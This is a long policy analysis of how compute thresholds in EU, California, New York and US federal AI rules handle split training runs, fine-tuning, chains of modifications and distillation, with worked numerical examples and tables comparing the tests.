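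The AI reports had a different problem, which the policy writer Dean Ball raised in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late-2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He asked how a cloud company could know a model's potential capabilities before anyone had trained it. He expected the department to settle on a compute threshold. California's SB 1047 had already used one for its customer checks, which applied only to customers who rented enough computing power to train a model the bill covered.

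The Bureau does not appear to have finalised the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the AI reports, though the identity checks also rested on a separate order from January 2021.

In November 2026 the Bureau introduced customer checks through its export controls on AI chips. Suppliers must now ask whether the customers of relevant foreign data centres have links to China or certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't give enough information, the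 Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule also adds together the computing power that these customers receive from "linked data centers", which are sites that share work as a single whole. WilmerHale expects this to require closer checks on more distant customers, because a permitted customer may be training a model for a restricted one. Many data centres will have to answer questions about their customers so that the Bureau can find the few that need a licence.

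### Checking declared and undeclared runs

The European Commission faces a similar task with fewer data centres in its territory. Erben and colleagues survey the options without recommending a system. They distinguish developers that underreport compute from those that do not report a model at all.

A regulator can check a reported compute figure against estimates based on hardware, the model's design and energy use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only an implausible gap, such as one of more than tenfold, as evidence of a violation. This test would catch a grossly false figure, but it would miss a developer that left out half of a split run, because the resulting gap would be within the normal range of error.

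Records from cloud companies are more independent. They show how many chips a customer rented, how the machines were connected and for how long. But they give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. They are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated or part of the same business. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest considering a voluntary system in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to show that the developer complied. This would not affect customers who have nothing to prove, but a dishonest developer could choose not to request the records.

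To find models that nobody has reported, a regulator could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, including their corporate structure and owners. It could also keep a map of large computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters with a rated speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Public announcements and records of chip sales could fill in much of the map. Erben and colleagues would use satellite images and other unilateral surveillance only as a last resort, against developers suspected of persistent fraud.

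Some of their other suggestions need no data on other customers. A regulator can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, and investigate if the model performs far better than expected from its reported compute. Employees can also report violations, and EU law already protects those who do. These methods are less precise than cloud records, but they involve much less incidental monitoring because they focus on particular models or companies.

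The EU already collects some information about models below its systemic-risk threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give this to regulators on request. The indicative line for general-purpose models is 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, the same ratio that Seferis and Fist propose.

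A 2025 draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and co-authors sets much lower limits, partly to make split training difficult. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), it would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23. Governments would monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24, and owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take four years to perform 10^24 operations, so an unregistered cluster could not easily reach the training limit alone, but it would reach the 10^22 monitoring threshold in about 15 days.

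Ball's Hyperdimensional essay puts the computing resources of most universities at a few hundred chips or fewer. If these were H100s, a university with 200 of them in one cluster would have about twelve times the registration limit. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards more powerful AI, so its limits are not a fair guide to what a transparency law needs. They do show how small a cluster can be and still be monitored when drafters want to prevent almost all splitting.

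| Scheme | Main limit | Where monitoring starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | About 10^23 FLOP, through documentation | In force |
| Seferis and Fist | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or any job with high speed or fast connections | Research design |
| US cloud proposal | Large models with potential uses in malicious cyber activity | Any foreign customer's account | Not finalised |
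| Scher and co-authors | 10^24 FLOP for training; 10^23 for fine-tuning | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster above 16 H100s | Draft agreement |

### Training across many sites

Ball thinks that decentralised training, in which a developer trains one model across several data centres, could make compute thresholds ineffective. Anyone who wanted to avoid customer checks could work out from the threshold how small each part had to be. He also expects the technology to improve, because almost everyone in AI has a legitimate reason to want it. Large companies can't always get enough electricity in one place, start-ups want to use spare capacity wherever it is available, and universities could pool their chips. Chinese developers need to make the most of the chips they can still get under export controls.

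In the same Hyperdimensional essay, Ball acknowledged that training across data centres with different owners might never work at the largest scale. He was not very worried that the leading companies would hide their training this way. Decentralised training does not change their legal position, because a model trained at five sites uses the same total compute as one trained at a single site. It mainly weakens detection methods that rely on finding one very large cluster or customer.

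It is harder to decide how the law should treat honest cooperation. Suppose 40 universities each contribute 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a shared model, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A clause that treated people acting together as one developer could make all 40 responsible for the model, even though none was avoiding the threshold and none could have reached it alone. A clause could instead place the duties on whoever coordinates the project, which would keep the model covered without regulating every contributor.

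Published experiments are still far smaller than this. According to Rahman, the largest run using DiLoCo, a family of methods that greatly reduces communication between sites, produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the 10^24 at which Seferis and Fist would start flagging jobs and about 1/200 of 10^26. The model's quality was similar to that of Llama 2 70B, from 2023. But runs have grown considerably since the experiments that Seferis and Fist relied on, which trained models with at most about a billion parameters.

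Seferis and Fist think split runs will remain detectable as long as the parts have to exchange a lot of data. Rahman is less optimistic, because his simulations suggest that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing threshold with hardware below the proposed registration limits, though at sharply rising cost. The simulations extrapolate far beyond any published experiment, and he says their results are especially uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. He recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chips, and rewarding whistleblowers. A memory limit would require more owners to register, including some whose chips are too slow to exceed the current limit.

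### Adding up a company's revenue or spending

The $500 million revenue test for the heavier state duties adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. California defines affiliates as companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. A large group therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. A laboratory with $5 million in revenue also meets the test if a large manufacturer bought it years ago. But the duties apply only if the laboratory also trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, so this probably affects very few companies.

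California does not clearly apply the same rule to compute. Its act defines a frontier developer as a person who trained, or began to train, a frontier model and used, or intends to use, more computing power on it than the threshold. If sister companies A and B each contributed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to a model, the total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company used that much. A court could treat them as one person, or decide that one was acting for the other. The affiliate clause does not settle the question, because it appears only in the revenue test.

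New York originally tested spending instead of revenue. As the legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, it applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Adding up spending across models did little to widen the law's scope. An ordinary model counted as a frontier model only if its compute cost more than $100 million, so its developer passed the spending test with that model alone. The total mattered only for developers whose frontier models were all distilled from other models, since a distilled model counted as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million. A company with 17 of these at $6 million each would have spent $102 million and been covered.

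The switch to the revenue test removed some companies from coverage and added others. A start-up that spent $300 million on training frontier models but had no sales would have been a large developer under the first version, but is not one now. A retail group with $10 billion in revenue that trained one model above 10^26 FLOP for $70 million would have been outside the first version, but now has the heavier duties. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how much AI development it does.

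### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would make the company the main subject of regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they propose rules for the largest AI developers, triggered by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that the risks also depend on how a company conducts research, protects its models and uses them internally. Rules for companies could also outlast a compute threshold, because they would not depend on one method of training.

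A trigger based on annual spending would remove much of the need to count split training runs as one. If the trigger were $1 billion a year, a developer that spent $1.2 billion would be covered however it divided its runs between models or cloud accounts. It could try to delay some spending until the next year, but this would slow its research. Regulators would also have less reason to monitor cloud customers, since they could rely on company accounts, which auditors already check.

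Developers could still avoid a spending trigger through their corporate structure. If a developer divided its work between two subsidiaries that spent $600 million each, neither would reach the trigger unless the law counted affiliates together. The law would also need rules for joint ventures, minority investments and research by contractors. It would have to define spending on AI research, including whether the cost of chips counts when a company buys them or is spread over the years it uses them.

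These problems are familiar in company and tax law, and they are probably easier to solve than finding a split training run. A subsidiary that spends $600 million a year has employees, bank accounts and suppliers, while a training run may leave only technical records that few people can see. Ownership rules can also cover companies by accident, but those companies are large and likely to be few.

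But a spending trigger covers a different set of developers. It could include a company that spends heavily on self-driving cars or product recommendations and has no frontier model, unless the law excluded such work. It would miss a smaller developer that trained a model as capable as frontier models for much less money. A law could add a compute threshold to cover that developer, but it would then need the rules on split runs again.

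Under the three state laws, a developer that splits a training run to stay below 10^26 FLOP avoids the duties, no matter how much revenue it and its affiliates have. The affiliate clauses therefore do not replace a rule on split runs.

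## Fine-tuning, and modifications built on modifications

One company can publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and another can train it further, or fine-tune it, without the two ever dealing with each other. Businesses routinely do this to draft contracts or answer customers' questions. A developer can take the same steps to avoid a compute threshold, by training a model to just below the threshold and doing the rest of the training as fine-tuning.

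### When a rule does not mention fine-tuning

Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos explain how a developer could have exploited this gap. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wants a better one. If it trains a new model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the order applies. If it uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train the old model on additional general data and calls this fine-tuning, it can argue that the order does not apply. The chips perform the same kind of operations in pre-training and fine-tuning, which differ only in the amount of training, the data and the effects.

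The government could have replied that the order meant all training. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define more precise technical conditions, which could have settled the question, but the Secretary had not done so when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote.

Adding the word "cumulative" to the order would have closed the gap. Pistillo and Villalobos advise against it because fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Much of it only teaches a model to follow instructions or behave as people prefer, and so many people fine-tune models that regulators could not keep track.

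A cumulative count causes a further problem when the original model is already above the threshold, because every later version is above it too. If a company that makes software for dentists spends a few hundred dollars adapting an open model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the adapted model's total exceeds 10^26. Whether the company has any duties then depends on whether the law counts the model's total compute or only the compute the company used.

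### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 set separate thresholds for fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final wording defined a "covered model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, or a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of over $10 million. An earlier version, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, had the same compute threshold for fine-tuning but no cost condition.

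At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $21 million, so the bill's $10 million cost condition would have had no effect at first. If prices halved every two years, the same fine-tuning would have cost less than $10 million from late 2026, and the bill would no longer have treated the result as a new covered model. Further price falls would have gradually excluded larger fine-tuning runs too.

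Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative". This category also included exact copies of a covered model, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. In an early draft, only the original developer had duties, not people who built on the model, according to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. Later, a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative only if it reached the 3 × 10^25 limit, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047*.

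The final definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting error. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of over $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor this kind of derivative, even though an exact copy was a derivative. The legislature almost certainly didn't intend that result, and a court might have interpreted the definition to avoid it.

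Supporters of open models objected to leaving responsibility with the original developer, because a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot see who modifies them or take them back. Some argued that any fine-tuning by someone else should end the original developer's responsibility. The 3 × 10^25 limit partly addressed this objection, because a company that did a lot of further training took over responsibility for the result.

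In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi calls the revised rule a big improvement with some awkward cases left, but rejects the broader demand because a developer could add safety measures that anyone could easily remove. If removing them also ended the developer's responsibility, there would in effect be no rules for open models. This is a good argument about safeguards, because a developer can predict that people will remove them. It is weaker when a modifier uses its own data to add new abilities, which the original developer may be unable to foresee.

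The limit was also a fixed amount of compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it came to 30% of the original compute, but for one trained with 10^27 FLOP it would have been only 3%. As models grew, proportionally smaller modifications would have shifted responsibility away from the original developer, unless the state agency in charge raised the limit, which it could have done from 2027.

SB 1047 left the gap in the executive order open. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill apparently counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already a covered model. A developer could have trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with the same amount again without being covered by the bill.

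### Whose compute counts in California

California's current law does cover that developer. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a model's compute includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer later makes to an existing model. The two amounts of 6 × 10^25 FLOP total 1.2 × 10^26, over the threshold.

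It is less clear how the rules apply when someone else carried out the original run. The cumulative count is part of the definition of a frontier model, but the separate definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that fine-tunes an open model trained with 10^26 FLOP may have a frontier model while having used far less compute itself.

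Commentators disagree about which definition in SB 53 determines whether companies that fine-tune someone else's model have duties. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill became law, relied on the definition of a developer and concluded that they had none. On that reading, a large company could license and customise a model without becoming a frontier developer. A reader replied under the article that the bill's compute count included the original training run, and asked why this would not apply to someone fine-tuning a model.

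Justin Curl writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025) that the statute "seems to say yes" to including the original model's compute when a company fine-tunes it. He gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check whether it had, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen.

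Curl also sees a problem with leaving out the original model's compute, because companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could then build products on open models and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight. He suggests counting all the compute but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exempt Airbnb, although officials would have to decide what counts as substantial.

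Law firms and policy groups mostly describe the cumulative count in general terms. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by Davis Polk (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* all include later fine-tuning in the total. JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate each one's cumulative compute. A company that follows this advice takes on extra paperwork even if the law doesn't apply to it.

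Official documents have not settled the question either. *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, repeats the words "the person has used" and describes the bill's main targets as developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power and have over $500 million in revenue. The California Department of Technology reproduces both definitions and took comments on them until June 1, 2026. Curl hoped the department would adopt his compromise, but under the act it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

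The statute's criteria for those recommendations favour counting only the modifier's own compute. The department must consider whether a person can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A modifier knows how much compute it used but often doesn't know the original developer's total. The department must also aim for a definition of frontier developers that covers those "themselves at the frontier".

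The narrower reading also fits the text better. If the original developer's compute counted as the modifier's, the words "the person has used" would have almost no effect. Under the narrower reading, both definitions still matter, because the cumulative count covers a developer that keeps training its own model. The drawback is that if two unrelated companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the result is a frontier model with no frontier developer.

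*More on SB 53* also raised the worry that the original developer might have to publish a new transparency report whenever someone else modified its model. The enacted law requires the report from a developer that deploys a substantially modified version, and defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. The original developer therefore seems to have no new duty if it does not distribute the modified version. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* similarly notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what happens downstream.

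The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed California's inclusion of fine-tuning and modifications in its compute count as a difference from New York's bill as it then stood. New York's amended act and the Illinois bill now have wording equivalent to California's, so the uncertainty about other people's models could arise in all three states. A court decision in one state would not bind courts in the others.

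### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

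The European Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. By the usual formula, training a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion new tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, while a model of 400 billion parameters needs 2.4 × 10^24. A fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover only the second modifier, though both used the same data. The AI Diffusion rule, a US export control from January 2025, since rescinded, also used a percentage for modified open models.

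The modifier's duties depend on whether the original model posed systemic risk. If it did not, the modifier has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original did pose systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on all the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

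The test probably covers very few companies today. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it and expects the number to grow as developers use more compute. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The one-third test sometimes covers too little. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.7 × 10^24, or 30%. The total of 1.17 × 10^25 is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the modifier added less than a third and the original provider's version is still below the threshold, so neither would normally have the systemic-risk duties. The original provider would have had all of them if it had done the extra training itself. The European Commission could still find the modification significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication.

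It may also be hard to tell who modified a model, because many companies fine-tune models through an online service without holding the parameters. In such cases, the Commission considers control over the parameters an important factor. If the original provider controls them, it may count as the modifier, and the compute could go towards its cumulative total.

### A limit of 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower fraction, counting fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, whether in one session or several. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, they look for the smallest increase in compute that measurably improves a model's general performance.

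Their data come from the "Chinchilla" paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which measured how a model's prediction error falls as its developer uses more compute. The error in that paper varied by about 1% for reasons other than compute, so Pistillo and Villalobos require a fall of 2% to be 95% certain of an improvement. They take the error to be proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. For the error to fall to 98% of its original value, compute must therefore rise by a factor of:

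0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.05, the value given earlier for early scaling studies, a 2% fall in error would require about 50% more compute. The EU's one-third limit corresponds to a fall of about 4.2% with the larger exponent and 1.4% with the smaller one. The 2% requirement also reflects how precisely researchers can measure error, which has little to do with danger. The formula describes general training, while companies often fine-tune on a small set of carefully chosen examples.

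Pistillo and Villalobos claim that their proposal would bring in models originally trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is wrong if the developer adds exactly 15%, because the total would be only about 1.7 × 10^25. To cross 10^26 by adding 15%, a model must start above:

10^26 / 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP

A model of 1.5 × 10^25 would need another 8.5 × 10^25 to reach the 10^26 threshold, more than five times its original compute. The 1.5 × 10^25 figure is 15% of the threshold, so it may come from confusing the size of the modification with the size of the original model.

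The mistake undermines part of their case that the rule would be easy to enforce. They counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the proposal sets no such minimum. A company could start with a much smaller model and cross the threshold by adding enough compute.

The argument that small organisations would be safe still holds. Under the proposal, the smallest modification that could take a model over the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP (15% of 8.7 × 10^25). This would cost about $9 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, while Pistillo and Villalobos give a figure of over $15 million. Individuals and most research groups could not afford either amount.

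The proposal would let some developers exceed the threshold slightly. A developer with a model trained on 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP could add 14% through fine-tuning and reach 1.13 × 10^26, and none of the added compute would count. That seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of leaving almost all ordinary fine-tuning out of the count.

### One small firm under every test

Suppose a firm uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an open model that took just over 10^26 FLOP to train. The fine-tuning uses about 0.01% of the original compute. It would cost about $7,000 at the 2024 price and take eight H100 chips about a month.

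| Test | Modification needed for coverage | Is 10^22 FLOP enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not specified | Unclear |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million | No |
| SB 53, counting only the firm's own compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | No |
| SB 53, counting the original run as well | Any material modification | Possibly |
| EU, original compute known | More than 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
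| EU, original compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | More than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | No |

The firm faces the clearest risk under the broad reading of SB 53. Even then, it could argue that such a small change was not "material", but the statute's phrase "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" could mean that all fine-tuning is material.

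If the broad reading applied, the firm's obligations would depend on its revenue. A small firm that released a substantially modified version would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue would also have to write and follow a full safety framework, which would probably cost far more than the $7,000 it spent on fine-tuning.

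### How a developer's secrecy affects its users

The EU's one-third test requires the modifier to know how much compute the original model took. If the modifier cannot reasonably be expected to know this and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This makes no difference for the firm in the table, but a company that makes a larger modification could become a provider because of it. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If it knows the original figure, the limit is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and it does not become a provider. If the original developer has kept the figure secret, the same modification exceeds the substitute limit, and the company takes on all the duties for a systemic-risk model.

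Secrecy about the original model's training compute matters more for larger models, because the substitute limit is fixed. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure has a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 40 times the substitute limit.

The difference can be even larger for models without systemic risk, where the substitute is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose such a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company that modified it with another 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of about $70,000, would be far below the true limit of 3 × 10^24 but above the substitute. It would have only the lighter duties, which cover its own changes.

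A modifier can usually work out the number of parameters in an open model from the files it downloads. To estimate the model's training compute, it also needs the number of training tokens, which the developer may not have published. The European Commission's summary of the documentation rules lists computational resources among the facts a provider must record for regulators, but not among those it must give to companies building on its model. The Commission may therefore be able to obtain the compute figure when the modifier cannot. Requiring providers to share that figure with modifiers would solve much of the problem with little extra work.

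Without a strict substitute, a modifier could escape the rule by claiming not to know the original compute, and a developer could help its business partners do the same by keeping the figure secret. But the rule makes the modifier bear the consequences of that secrecy, even though the modifier often has no influence over what the original developer publishes.

### Five firms in a row

All these tests become harder to apply when companies build on each other's modifications. Suppose training a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and five unrelated companies then improve it one after another. Each adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 10% of the original compute, and publishes the result for the next company to build on.

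| Firm | Its own addition | All additions so far | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Third | 10% | 30% | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Fourth | 10% | 40% | 1.12 × 10^25 |
| Fifth | 10% | 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 |

If the EU applies its one-third test to each firm separately, none becomes a provider. The final model took 50% more compute to train than the original and is above the systemic-risk threshold, but no firm has the duties that apply to such models. If one company had done all five rounds, it would have added 4 × 10^24 FLOP, passed the one-third limit and become the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP.

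If the EU instead applied the test to the whole chain, the fourth and fifth firms would become providers, because the additions reach 40% with the fourth firm's work. The fourth firm would have duties even though it did no more than the first, which has none. A 15% limit on the whole chain would already cover the second firm. Under a rule based only on total compute, the third firm would be the first to cross 10^25.

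The two readings of SB 53 give similarly different results. If every amount were ten times larger, the original model would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP and each firm would have added 8 × 10^24. The third, fourth and fifth firms would then have models above 10^26 FLOP and could all be frontier developers if the original model and earlier modifications count, but none of them would be if only a firm's own compute counts.

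A test applied to each modifier separately has another weakness if it compares the modification with the version just before it. Five firms could each add a third of the compute behind the version they received without passing the limit, and the total would grow by a factor of (4/3)^5, or about 4.2. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would reach about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission refers to the compute of "the original model" but does not explain which version this means in a chain of modifications. If it always means the first version, the five firms could increase the total by a factor of only about 2.7.

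Counting the whole chain has practical problems too. The fourth firm needs compute figures from the original developer and three other companies, any of which may not have kept records. The total may also overstate how much the model has gained, because later fine-tuning can weaken what earlier fine-tuning taught it. A model that five firms trained in turn on law, medicine, poetry, chemistry and customer service may not be much more capable in general than the original.

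A sensible rule would add modifications together when one company made them or arranged for others to make them, and otherwise judge each firm by its own contribution. The European Commission already treats work done on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own. The rule would cover a developer that divided its training among five contractors, but it would not combine the work of five unrelated firms that modified the same model. It would also leave the unrelated firms' final model without a responsible provider, which may become a more serious problem if long chains of large modifications become common.

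A minimum for added compute could limit the harm from counting whole chains. If the law exempted any firm that added less than 1% of the original compute, the firm that used 10^22 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^26 would never become responsible for what others had done. But a firm could then divide its work into steps just under 1%, so the law would have to count each firm's own steps together before applying the minimum.

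### Small modifications with large effects

Every test based on the size of a modification assumes that small modifications matter little. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adjusts how it uses them. They also acknowledge exceptions, quoting Lee Sharkey and colleagues (2023) on UL2R, a method that greatly improved a model's results on various tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

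Two more recent models, Erben and colleagues' small mathematics model and Tülu 405B, also improved after further training that used at most about 2% of their original compute. The mathematics model improved greatly but in a narrow area, while Tülu 405B improved modestly over a broader one. Neither model's further training would count as a significant modification under the EU's one-third test, SB 1047's limit or the 15% proposal.

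Lowering the limit would not solve this. For an open model of 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 0.1% would be 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $70,000 in 2024. That limit would cover many ordinary businesses and still miss a modification like Tülu's. Removing a model's safeguards may take even less compute, and would make the model more dangerous without making it more capable.

The EU has some room to deal with such cases, because its underlying test is whether generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. The European Commission could decide that a very small modification met this test, for instance if it taught a model to help with biological weapons. But the Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third figure almost as a firm rule, so anyone whose modification fell below that figure would have good reason to think they had no duties.

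The original developer is often better placed to deal with small modifications. Before releasing a model's parameters, the developer can fine-tune the model on dangerous subjects, or try to remove its safeguards, and see how much changes. This makes more sense than asking thousands of later users to assess a model they did not build, and it supports the part of SB 1047 that left the original developer responsible for small changes. Such testing works less well for data or training methods that nobody had thought of at the time of release.

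## Distillation and other ways of needing less training compute

A company that fine-tunes a model starts from that model's weights, so a law can at least identify an original and a modified version. Distillation produces a separate model, the student, which can start from random weights and learn only from the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. Most laws count the student's training compute from zero, without adding the teacher's. A developer could therefore build a model with much of a frontier model's ability and recorded compute far below the threshold.

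### How a student learns from its teacher

In ordinary pre-training, the developer has a model predict each token of a text and adjusts it towards the token that actually came next. In distillation, the developer also runs the text through the teacher, which gives a probability for every possible next token, and adjusts the student until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. For example, if a text continues "She took the tablets with" with "water", the teacher might give 60% to "water", 20% to "food" and 10% to "milk". The student learns from this one example what it would otherwise have to work out from many texts.

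A developer can also have the teacher write text and train the student on it as ordinary data. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so it works with commercial models that return only text. Epoch AI calls this synthetic data generation and reserves "distillation" for training on probabilities, but New York's legislators treated both as distillation.

The student needs less compute because it learns more from each token and usually has fewer parameters than the teacher. But the project as a whole may not save any compute. Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute in making a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its predictions.

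The best-known measurements are old. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* also cites TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and MiniMA, whose developers used 50 times less compute. In a 2018 reinforcement learning experiment, a student with several expert teachers needed only about a tenth of the steps to match a model trained from scratch, and later surpassed it.

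These experiments all predate 2025 and mostly used models far smaller than today's. More recent evidence shows that distillation is common at the frontier but doesn't show how much compute it saves there. Meta trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models by distilling a larger one called Behemoth. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, largely with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, accounted for about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

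Pistillo and Villalobos conclude from the older results that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. They base this partly on comparisons between students and their teachers, but a regulator needs to compare the student with an equally capable model trained without a teacher. Their paper includes one such comparison, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones while using 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

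### One student under four rules

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, which takes just over 10^26 FLOP. It then uses the teacher to generate a trillion tokens of private text, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Finally, it trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text, which takes 10^24 FLOP.

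The EU's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model from the student model's total, but include the compute used to generate private data. The student's total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute the developer used to produce the finished system, including the teacher's, which would bring the student's total to about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP.

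Pistillo and Villalobos offer two alternatives. A law could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, however much compute the student used. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models about tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. It counted a student as a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million and its teacher had taken more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the student in this example cost about $700,000, which is below the $5 million threshold.

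| Rule | How it applies to the student | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 3 × 10^24 FLOP against 10^25 | No presumption of systemic risk |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, at either 10^25 or 10^26 |
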